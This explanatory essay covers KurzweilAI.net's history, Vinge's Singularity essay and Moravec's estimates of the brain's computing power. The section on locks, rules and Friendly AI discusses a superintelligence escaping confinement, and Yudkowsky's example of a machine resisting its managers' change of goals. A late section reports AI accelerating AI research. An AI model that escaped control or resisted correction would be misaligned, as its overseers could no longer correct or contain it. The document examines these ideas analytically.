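# KurzweilAI.net's collection of essays on the Singularity, machine minds and nanotechnology

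## The website, its themed sections and where the essays are now

KurzweilAI.net was a website that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil opened in February 2001. It gathered essays, books and talks about machine intelligence and the human future, by Kurzweil himself and by scientists, engineers, philosophers and novelists. The site arranged them by subject for readers with no technical training. It has since changed its name and address, and most of the arrangement by subject is gone.

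Two ideas recur throughout the collection. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, and many of the site's writers hoped it would lead to machines that build products by placing molecules exactly where a design specifies.

Kurzweil, born in 1948, was the principal developer of the first machine that read print aloud to blind people. He had written two books on intelligent machines by the time the site opened. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, wrote the best-known account of the Singularity, *Technological Singularity* (1993). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to match and then pass human intelligence within decades.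 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to explain thinking as the combined work of many simple processes. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, introduced molecular machinery to a wide public with *Engines of Creation* (1986).

### The launch at TED11

Kurzweil unveiled the site on 22 February 2001 in Monterey, California, at TED11, that year's Technology, Entertainment, Design conference. The company's press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), describes the intended readers as the "educated lay public" and names Kurzweil as chief executive and editor-in-chief. A subsidiary of his research company, Kurzweil Technologies, ran the site. From the start, it collected other people's work and gave Kurzweil a platform for his own. Its opening attractions included a summary of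 his next book, *The Singularity is Near*, and a new round of his argument with Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, over whether to give up research on dangerous technologies.

Ramona, a chatterbot (a program that holds conversations) with an animated human face, greeted visitors to the site. Visitors typed questions, and Ramona answered aloud with moving lips and a suitable expression. The company had prepared spoken explanations of hundreds of "thoughts", its word for the concepts on the site, and each came with articles, glossary definitions and links. Ramona also had a fictional life story as a rock singer. Kurzweil performed in that role at TED11, while software turned him into Ramona in real time.

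The press release makes the promotional claim that Ramona was the first lifelike conversational avatar on the web. It also says Kurzweil expected people to talk with such characters on websites and by telephone "over the next several years", to find information, make reservations and buy things. He was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. Apple did not put the spoken assistant Siri on its phones until 2011, and for years afterwards Siri and its rivals handled little beyond simple commands.

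Ramona's answers worked together with "The Brain", a hierarchical visual map of ideas made with software from TheBrain Technologies. The map showed how one thought, such as nanotechnology, was related to the others on the site, and visitors could follow those relations through the collection. Someone who did not yet know what to search for, or whose name to look up, could start from a word.

### From "Origin" to an article

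Archived pages from the site's first design show articles under a top heading, "Origin", and then under a themed section. Kurzweil's précis, for example, was in the section called The Singularity. Terms in the articles had glossary entries and authors had entries of their own, and both kinds of entry listed related pieces. The précis mentions Vinge's 1993 paper, so a reader could go from there to Vinge's author entry and then to the paper itself. Glossary entries such as the one for nanotechnology led to pieces in other sections.

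The site called each section a "meme", Richard Dawkins's term for an idea that spreads from mind to mind. The web address of the précis, which Molloy (2001) copied into a mailing-list message that February, includes a folder named "meme1". Archived pages confirm five section names: The Singularity, Will Machines Become Conscious?, How to Build a Brain, Nanotechnology, and Dangerous Futures. There were probably at least two more, since *The Ray Kurzweil Reader* (2005), a notice in the American hobbyist magazine Make:, describes a free PDF of thirty essays in seven memes. The most likely subjects for the other two are immortality and virtual reality, which the launch press release lists among the site's topics but not as section titles.

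All thirty essays in the *Reader* are by Kurzweil, which reflects his prominence in the collection. They date from 2001 to 2003 and range from a review of the film *The Matrix Reloaded* to "Human Body Version 2.0". The website also carried work by other writers. Amara D. Angelica, its editor for many years, did much of the daily editing.

### Reprints, books, transcripts and new writing

KurzweilAI.net reprinted pieces from magazines, institutes and other websites, sometimes within hours. *What is the Singularity?* (2001), an introduction by John Smart, appeared on Smart's site, Singularity Watch, on 27 February 2001 and on KurzweilAI.net the same day. The editors also accepted pieces that were not finished essays. Drexler's *Nanotechnology* (2001), subtitled "Six Lessons from Sept. 11", started as a letter to supporters of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired and which works to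 prepare society for nanotechnology. KurzweilAI.net posted the letter on 13 December 2001, including its closing appeal for money, which mentioned a donor's offer to match gifts up to $35,000 until the end of January 2002.

The site published books in extracts or in full. *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, was posted on 26 July 2001 and samples a book sold in shops. *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002) went online in full. It grew out of a debate over Kurzweil's views at a 1998 technology conference, and Jay W. Richards edited it for the Discovery Institute, a Seattle organisation better known for promoting intelligent design. Four contributors attack Kurzweil's views. The philosopher John Searle denies that running a program is enough for understanding. The biologist Michael Denton argues that organisms differ in kind from machines, the ecologist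 Thomas Ray doubts that digital intelligence would resemble human intelligence, and William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, objects to Kurzweil's materialism. Kurzweil opens the volume and replies to each of them.

The site carried critics as well as believers, and a visitor could read Searle at length in his own words. It also carried both sides of Kurzweil's wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who bet in 2002 that no computer would pass for a human being in conversation by 2029. But Kurzweil usually had the last word, and he often chose the other contributors. When the magazine *The Futurist* printed his article *Reinventing humanity* (2006), the online version linked to replies by five people. At least three of them, Smart, Broderick and the physician Terry Grossman, had already written for the site or let it reprint their work, and Grossman was Kurzweil's co-author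 on a book about life extension. Kurzweil answered only the reply from Richard Eckersley, an Australian researcher on well-being and social progress.

The collection includes transcripts of talks and interviews. *The Human Machine Merger* (2001) is a talk that Kurzweil gave in July 2000 at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics. The site posted it on 29 August 2001 with a video of nearly two hours. *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality* (2006) is an interview that David Jay Brown conducted for a book on 8 February 2006. The site published it a month later, before the book came out.

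Some pieces were first published on the site and had passed no other editor. One is Grossman's *The Transhuman Singularity*, dated 27 March 2001, which mixes forecasts with jokes, theology and advice from Grossman's own book on living forever. Grossman acknowledges that Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the moment when machines become more intelligent than people, but he uses it to mean the moment when people become immortal. He predicted that permanent artificial hearts would be available by 2010, synthetic lungs and kidneys by 2015 and synthetic brains by 2035. At the end of 2015, no implantable synthetic lung or kidney was in ordinary medical use. Little on the page helped a lay reader distinguish this sort of article from a conference paper like Vinge's.

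### What the site added to texts that were already free

Some of the famous texts on KurzweilAI.net were also available elsewhere. Moravec's university pages hosted a copy of Vinge's essay, with a notice from Vinge allowing anyone to reproduce it in full for noncommercial purposes. Drexler's website offered *Engines of Creation* for free by 2009 at the latest. Smart's introduction was on Singularity Watch, and Drexler's letter had gone out to Foresight's members. KurzweilAI.net made these texts easier to find, but it did more to improve access to printed material and live talks, such as Broderick's extracts, the chapters by Kurzweil's critics and the SIGGRAPH talk.

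The editors' larger contribution was the headnotes and links they added to the texts. They wrote the headnotes to show newcomers what an article was and why it mattered. The one above Drexler's letter identifies him as Foresight's chairman and summarizes the letter in two sentences, so that an outsider can follow a message meant for insiders. The headnote to *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil's reply to Joy, explains Joy's proposal, names *Interactive Week* as the first publisher and links to another response, by the philosopher Max More. Both responses reject Joy's proposal, so the selection and links that made the subject easier to enter also led readers towards Kurzweil's side of it.

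The glossary worked in much the same way. In April 2002 Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, linked to its entry on the brain, and Downes's *Brain* (2002) preserves the wording. Most of the entry is basic anatomy, covering neurons, supporting tissue, the skull and the opening through which the brain joins the spinal cord. The final sentence places thoughts in the brain "as chemical and electrical processes". That is a large assumption to put into a definition when the collection has a section on whether machines will become conscious.

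It is hard to establish how many people used the site, because little evidence survives. The earliest comes from enthusiasts and includes Molloy's message, which is still online. Molloy sent it on 24 February 2001, two days after the launch, to the Extropians list, a forum for people who wanted technology to overcome human limits. Another member, who signed as Hal, had just called the précis "a pretty good essay" after joking about its first line, which promises the reader $40 trillion. Molloy replied by pasting in the text and remarking that "you never know when these things might disappear from the Net".

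Bryan Hall's *KurzweilAI.Net*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's news page, repeats the press release almost word for word. It shows that the announcement reached people interested in nanotechnology, but is little evidence of whether they read the articles. Downes wrote for teachers, who are closer to the public Kurzweil had in mind, but a counter beside his item showed only 382 in August 2025. The computer engineering department of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok put Vinge's essay on a reading list, but it used Vinge's own version, with his copyright notice, so it didn't need Kurzweil's site. Much later The Forge, a website for the education of the Australian armed forces, listed the site under an interim name, Kurzweil Network, and described it as a small digest of science and technology stories, with Kurzweil's own writings attached.

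None of this evidence includes visitor numbers. It fits a site that people already interested in the subject noticed immediately and some teachers and institutions found later. There is no proof that the site reached the wider lay public mentioned in the press release.

### Where the essays are now

Kurzweil's site is now called the Kurzweil Library, and its purpose has narrowed. In 2001 the company advertised it as a showcase for "leading visionaries". In 2025 its main page, *stories on progress*, described the site as offering a digest of technology news and the complete set of Kurzweil's writings and commentary. The library's description of itself relates the collection to themes from his books. Other people's essays are still there, but neither of the library's descriptions mentions them.

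The themed sections disappeared first. A copy from 2024 presents the essays as a single list in date order, on 34 pages of about ten titles each. By 2026 they had moved to a separate site, writingsbyraykurzweil.com, where the list runs to 15 pages of fifteen. These page counts give estimates of roughly 340 titles for the older list and at most 225 for the newer one. The newer site has separate headings for columns, book features, reviews, dialogues and memories, and the *Futurist* article is now on a third site, for press coverage and appearances, so the difference does not mean that more than a hundred essays have vanished. The sorting is uneven, since a "Singularity Chat" between Vinge and Kurzweil remains among the essays although dialogues have their own heading.

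The loss of authors' names does more harm than the loss of themes. Copies from 2025 on the library's main site still print "by K. Eric Drexler" and "by John Smart" beside the date. On the 2026 site, the line under the title often gives only a date. Broderick's name survives because the source note includes it, and Brown's because it is in his essay's title. To identify the author of *The Transhuman Singularity*, a reader has to connect the phrase "my recent book" to the fourth footnote, which lists that book under Grossman's name. *Parallel universes, the Matrix, and superintelligence* (2003) opens with a question to an unnamed physicist about the burning issues of the day. The physicist is Michio Kaku, a well-known popular writer on string theory.

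The problem is worse in the lists, which show only titles. One page of the Kurzweil Library includes "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on building things atom by atom. His name is missing, and the site is presented in its address as Ray Kurzweil's writings. The same page lists "What is Friendly AI?" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "When Machines Outsmart Humans" by Nick Bostrom and "Robots, Re-Evolving Mind" by Moravec, also without their names. The last entry on another page is "Why I Think I Will Win", which is by Kapor. The only clue to this is the entry above it, the title of Kurzweil's response. A newcomer could easily think Kurzweil wrote everything listed.

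Dates on the later site can also be misleading. *Promise + Peril* has the date 1 January 2024 under its title, and the true year, 2000, a few lines further down. A page called *the INDEX for essays* (2023) might have made up for the missing themes, but a copy from 2025 had no entries, only a sentence identifying the page as the index. In March 2026 the front page of the writings site described the section as under construction, ahead of an autumn expansion.

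Most of the essays have outlasted the editorial material that surrounded them on the site. For what Vinge or Drexler argued, the better sources are the copies that the authors or their first publishers put online, which carry the author's name. The archived pages of the old site are the best source for the headnotes, the posting dates and the sections that once connected these writers.

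## Vinge's 1993 essay and what "the Singularity" means

Vinge first presented his essay at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* printed it that winter with small changes. KurzweilAI.net posted the essay on the site's launch day, under a headnote that credits it with introducing the idea of the Singularity.

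Vinge says that other people had much of the idea before him. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He also quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge himself had used the word "singularity" before 1993. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), he dated his first use to a 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and his next to the magazine *OMNI* in 1983.

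The essay made the idea more definite by treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence, but not Good's hope that the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

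### From faster hardware to a runaway

Vinge lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might wake up together. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the brain itself. Only one route has to work, which makes success more likely, but the first three depend on better computer hardware.

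Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge expected that trend to continue. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising artificial intelligence within thirty years, so Vinge gave dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

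Those dates depend on how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most researchers believed, so the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge also expected many false starts in the software, so that machine minds would arrive only after hardware was well past the brain's power.

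Vinge's argument for runaway improvement in machine intelligence starts from evolution. Animals solve new problems at about the speed of natural selection, which tests each solution in the world. People can test solutions in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and they could also design their own successors, producing each generation sooner than the last. Vinge thought the "Posthuman era" might begin a month or two after the first such machine emerged, or even a day or two. This assumes that the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of designing a better mind, and he gives little argument for that.

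Vinge did not believe that governments could prevent any of this, even if all of them feared it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance leaves it to its competitors. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against a treaty with inspections, because governments that can check on one another have less reason to race. Vinge doesn't discuss such a treaty.

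### Locks, rules and Friendly AI

Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge answers by asking the reader to imagine being locked at home, with only a limited data connection to keepers who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the keepers. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out.

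The arithmetic shows that the keepers could not follow such a mind's reasoning as it happened, but not that the mind would escape. Escape depends on what the connection allows through and what the keepers do with the answers, and even unlimited time to think may not be enough.

Vinge calls this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" because it is only a human-level mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak form, and that the strong form was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

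Another way to control a superhuman mind would be to build rules into it. Vinge objects that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. *What is Friendly AI?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, appeared on Kurzweil's site on 3 May 2001 and takes a different approach. Yudkowsky rejects the idea of a hostile machine restrained by safeguards. He argues that hostility, like other human traits, would not appear in a program unless something put it there. The task is to create a mind that wants to be benevolent, and if it ever stops wanting that, "you've already lost".

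Yudkowsky gives the example of a car-factory machine whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. If the managers decide they want red cars, a machine that holds its goal as absolute will resist the change, because it can predict that a future self with a different goal would paint fewer cars green. This resistance requires neither anger nor a survival instinct. Yudkowsky proposes that the machine treat its goals as it treats its beliefs about facts. It would hold them as probably right, know that they came from fallible people, and accept corrections from those people as new information.

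This meets part of Vinge's objection, since a machine that wants to accept correction doesn't need restraints that would make it less capable. Competition remains a problem. Yudkowsky believed that making an artificial mind friendly would take little work compared with building one at all, but he also thought that faster computers would make only the building easier. A developer in a hurry could therefore skip the work on friendliness. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design at book length, but in the short essay Yudkowsky concedes that nobody could yet say for certain that a Friendly AI was possible.

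### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that joining people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain, and that every better way of finding or sharing information adds to what a person can do. He claimed that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

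Vinge's suggestions for research are modest next to the rest of the essay. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and software that would let a group work better than its best member. He also wanted decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving it. He pointed out that a direct connection to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

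Vinge had hoped this approach would be safer, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" whose members still had their evolved competitive instincts. A machine built from scratch might be kinder. He repeated the point nine years later in his chat with Kurzweil, saying that humans carry so much baggage that he didn't know which of them to trust as the first godlike one.

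### Reasons it might not happen

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the Singularity will happen. Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computers could not have minds. If they were right, or if neurons were much more powerful than people thought, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would have superb machines, but none would become aware, and the period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

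By 1998 Vinge had a more specific worry, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in chips would give only steady progress in programs. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he suggested testing it by watching how engineers built their largest systems. If they went on specifying every step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Engineers now train large neural networks on examples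 instead of writing out their behaviour, so by Vinge's test the evidence favours the Singularity.

Vinge was replying to critics brought together by the economist Robin Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Those who did not included Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler.

Several of the 13 attacked Vinge's claim that the future beyond the Singularity is unknowable. Vinge had compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a greater mind. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He even described a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which had extraordinarily good intuition because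 much more was going on underneath. He still claimed that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in that wording and turned to the question of timing.

On timing, Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Engineers had been getting better tools for decades, but their design problems had become harder too, and Moore's law had not sped up. Max More, an advocate of using technology to overcome human limits, added that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, find money and work with slow institutions. Vinge still expected a fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He most feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race in which two states spied on each other's programs and took bigger and bigger chances in the final hours.

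### Walls, surges and infinities

More returned to the subject on Kurzweil's site, where *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) set out three meanings of the word. The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. In the second, which More associated with Moravec, artificial minds take over progress and leave humans behind. The third is a surge, a historically brief but continuous change in the human condition, which More himself expected, most likely around the middle of the century. He also worried that a sudden Singularity on a fixed date would attract people who wanted a "Future Rapture" and would leave the work to others. Kurzweil agreed about the passivity but suggested that perhaps religions had hijacked the Singularity, rather than the reverse.

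Kurzweil also preferred the surge. He told More that a wall implies infinite change at some moment, while his own formulas gave growth that was very fast but always finite. He had already argued over this with Moravec and Vinge in the "Singularity Math Trialogue", an exchange on KurzweilAI.net. Its page is dated March 2001 but includes letters from October 2003, so the editors must have added to it later.

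Moravec's model has two quantities, knowledge W and computer power V, with V = exp(W). Each equal addition to knowledge therefore multiplies computer power by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers instead add the knowledge, at a rate equal to their own power, then dW/dt = exp(W), and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. Power is 1 at one unit of time before zero, 10 at a tenth of a unit and 1,000 at a thousandth. It becomes infinite at t = 0, which is a mathematical singularity.

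Much weaker feedback can have the same result. Take dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1 at t = 0. If the exponent were exactly 1, growth would be exponential. With n = 10, the exponent is 1.1, and the solution, x = (n/(n−t))^n, becomes infinite at t = 10. Kurzweil's alternative is dx/dt = x(1 + log x). Its solution, x = exp(exp(t) − 1), grows double exponentially but is finite at every time.

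| Time t | Plain exponential | Feedback with n = 10 | Kurzweil's double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 5.57 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | about 10^9565 |

With these constants, Kurzweil's curve stays far above the curve that goes to infinity until just before that curve becomes infinite. So a formula can predict change too fast for anyone to follow even if it never reaches infinity.

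Past data could not show which formula was right. At t = 1 the n = 10 curve is only about 5 per cent above the plain exponential, and estimates of computing power from machines of different designs are less accurate than that. Kurzweil told More that computer power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. This counts against a plain exponential, which has a constant doubling time, but it fits both of the other formulas because his figures are rounded. Under the n = 10 formula the doubling time falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero. Under Kurzweil's it eventually shrinks by about the same proportion in each period and never reaches zero. If the doubling time kept falling at a constant rate, computing power would become infinite around 2050.

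The choice of formula matters less to Vinge's idea than Kurzweil supposed. Vinge said repeatedly that he did not mean anything would become infinite. He borrowed the word from physics and mathematics, where a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) considered "horizon" as a replacement but thought it suggested something too much like earlier technological changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to adapt to.

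### A break or a merger

Vinge and Kurzweil compared their views in a June 2002 online chat for the science-fiction website SCIFI.COM, which Kurzweil's site reprinted two days later. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2029 and then far surpass it. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when technology would "appear to tear the fabric of human understanding". Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked why it would take so long. Kurzweil answered that one machine able to pass as human would not transform history immediately, because people would need time to build many more, improve them and combine them with nanotechnology.

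Vinge and Kurzweil agreed that whether the change looks like a singularity depends on the observer. Vinge quoted Moravec's remark that someone whose intelligence improves along with the machines' sees no singularity, while someone with only human intellect might find the change unknowable. Kurzweil expected most people to keep up, starting by putting billions of tiny robots into the capillaries of their brains and gradually evolving into the machines. Vinge thought that unenhanced humans would probably be left behind, and that the second and third generations of superhuman minds might follow within weeks. Kurzweil's timeline would give people about fifteen years to adapt after the first human-level machine, while Vinge's faster scenario would give them almost no time.

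### The window and the feedback in 2026

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The period Vinge predicted has four years left.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence about the feedback his argument depends on. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

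The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

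AI is already speeding up the development of AI. People still take part in the work, so this is closer to intelligence amplification than to a machine redesigning itself. The speedup weakens Hanson's objection, at least for now. If the easy improvements were running out quickly, better tools would not have doubled the pace, and METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Hanson was thinking mainly of growth in the whole economy, and a benchmark index does not measure whether factories, hospitals and governments are changing any faster.

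Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out its own development, less than a year away. That would fall within Vinge's window. But one year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from, and like the formulas in the Trialogue, it is consistent with a runaway, a fast but finite exponential, or a single jump to a higher speed.

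The record is also incomplete because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Vinge based his case against bans on this kind of competition, in which nobody wants to give a rival the next advance.

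## Machine minds: Moravec on robot evolution, Minsky on thinking

Vinge's dates for the Singularity depended on how much computing a brain does, and he reported Moravec's figure. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which KurzweilAI.net posted on 27 March 2001, Moravec (2000) explains how he reached that figure and what kind of robots he expected to follow. He begins with the computers of the 1950s, which did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks but took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks when researchers connected them to cameras and mechanical arms.

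### Why arithmetic is easy and seeing is hard

Moravec thought computers had looked powerful because they were competing with people at arithmetic, which people do badly. The brain uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire it into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than an early computer. People are extremely good at seeing and moving because, for hundreds of millions of years, animals that were slow to notice food or danger tended to die. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec adds that rational thought may be less than a hundred thousand years old and that the parts of the brain devoted to it are not well organised. Researchers now call this contrast between reasoning and perception or movement Moravec's paradox.

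Robots improved little between 1960 and 1990, even though computing was getting steadily cheaper. Moravec attributes this to laboratories buying cheaper computers instead of faster ones. An AI researcher's computer cost millions of dollars in 1960 and a few thousand in 1990, but it still ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Computing power then rose to 1,000 MIPS by 2000, and robots began to map unfamiliar offices.

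In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) matched robot skills to the computing power they need. A program with 1 MIPS can track a white line. With 10 MIPS it can follow a patch of grey, as smart bombs do, and with 100 it can follow a road. It takes 1,000 MIPS to get a rough sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. Programmers tuned the 1 MIPS programs by hand, but the 100 MIPS programs had so many settings that they had to learn them from examples. People still had to invent these methods, which faster hardware made practical.

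### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is the easiest part of the nervous system to compare with a computer program, because robot vision does a similar job. Moravec describes a patch of tissue two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. It detects edges or motion in a million regions of the image about ten times a second, for a total of ten million detections a second. A well-written program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection. Even at 100 instructions each, matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

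Moravec then scales the estimate by weight. A disc of that size weighs about 0.03 grams, so a gram of nerve tissue would be equivalent to between 30,000 and 100,000 MIPS, depending on whether a detection takes 100 instructions or 300. He uses 50,000, which gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain, and rounds this to "almost 100 million".

Moravec calls this a risky extrapolation. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina, which nobody knew. His inputs were also imprecise. In 1998 he had described a retina five times as thick and with less than a third of the area, with 100 instructions per detection, and still arrived at 100 million MIPS. The figure is probably accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

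Moravec offered chess as a second check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way of measuring that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. Later software further weakened the comparison. In 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while examining a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue did.

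Personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak by Moravec's measure. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s and every eighteen months in the 1980s. Twenty doublings would therefore take twenty years at the 1990s rate and thirty at the 1980s rate, hence his "two or three decades".

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) takes Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second as a lower bound. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later worked at Oxford, pointed out that this figure relies on programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons very efficiently. For an upper bound, he supposed that a computer had to simulate every neuron. With 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses on each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, that takes about 10^17 operations a second.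 The upper bound is a thousand times the lower one, a gap of only ten doublings. Bostrom expected the best computers to pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024.

Both forecasts were right. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018. Moravec himself forecast machines with "brains" costing about $1,000 in the 2020s. A $1,000 graphics card in 2025 did around 50 trillion operations a second, half of his figure. An operation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of his instructions, but an error of a factor of two after 27 years is very small.

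### Ten million times as fast as evolution

Moravec also compared the growth of computer memory with the growth of nervous systems. He counted the neurons in the largest brains at various points in the fossil record, then looked for when large computers held a similar number of bits.

| Animals | Years ago | Neurons | When computers held about as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | 570 million | a few hundred | 1940 |
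| Earliest vertebrates | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | 370 million | a few million | 1965 |
| Small mammals | 220 million | several hundred million | between 1985 and 1995 |
| Early primates | less than 65 million | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 30 million | 20 billion | 2000 |
| Humans | today | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) |

Computers grew about as much in ten years as nervous systems did in a hundred million, so Moravec concluded that engineers were "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" at ten million times the original speed. His arithmetic holds up over the whole range, which took evolution 570 million years and would have taken computers 65, a ratio of nearly nine million.

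Moravec admits that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, and says correctly that a different match would leave the slope unchanged. But it would move every date. In 1998 he had put the brain's memory in its 100 trillion synapses, at a byte each. That makes 8,000 bits per neuron, and at the growth rate in the table, computers would need about thirty more years to catch up. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) instead estimated memory from the rate at which people learn. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had found that people retain no more than about 2 bits per second from what they read, see or hear. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years adds up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Moravec's 1998 estimate is a quarter of a million times as large.

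So the comparison is no basis for predicting when anything will arrive. It is also a poor measure of ability, since elephants have more neurons than people do. Even Moravec's forecast for memory was too early. He expected a hundred billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, to be standard by 2005, but ordinary personal computers had about one gigabyte then and took more than another decade to reach his figure.

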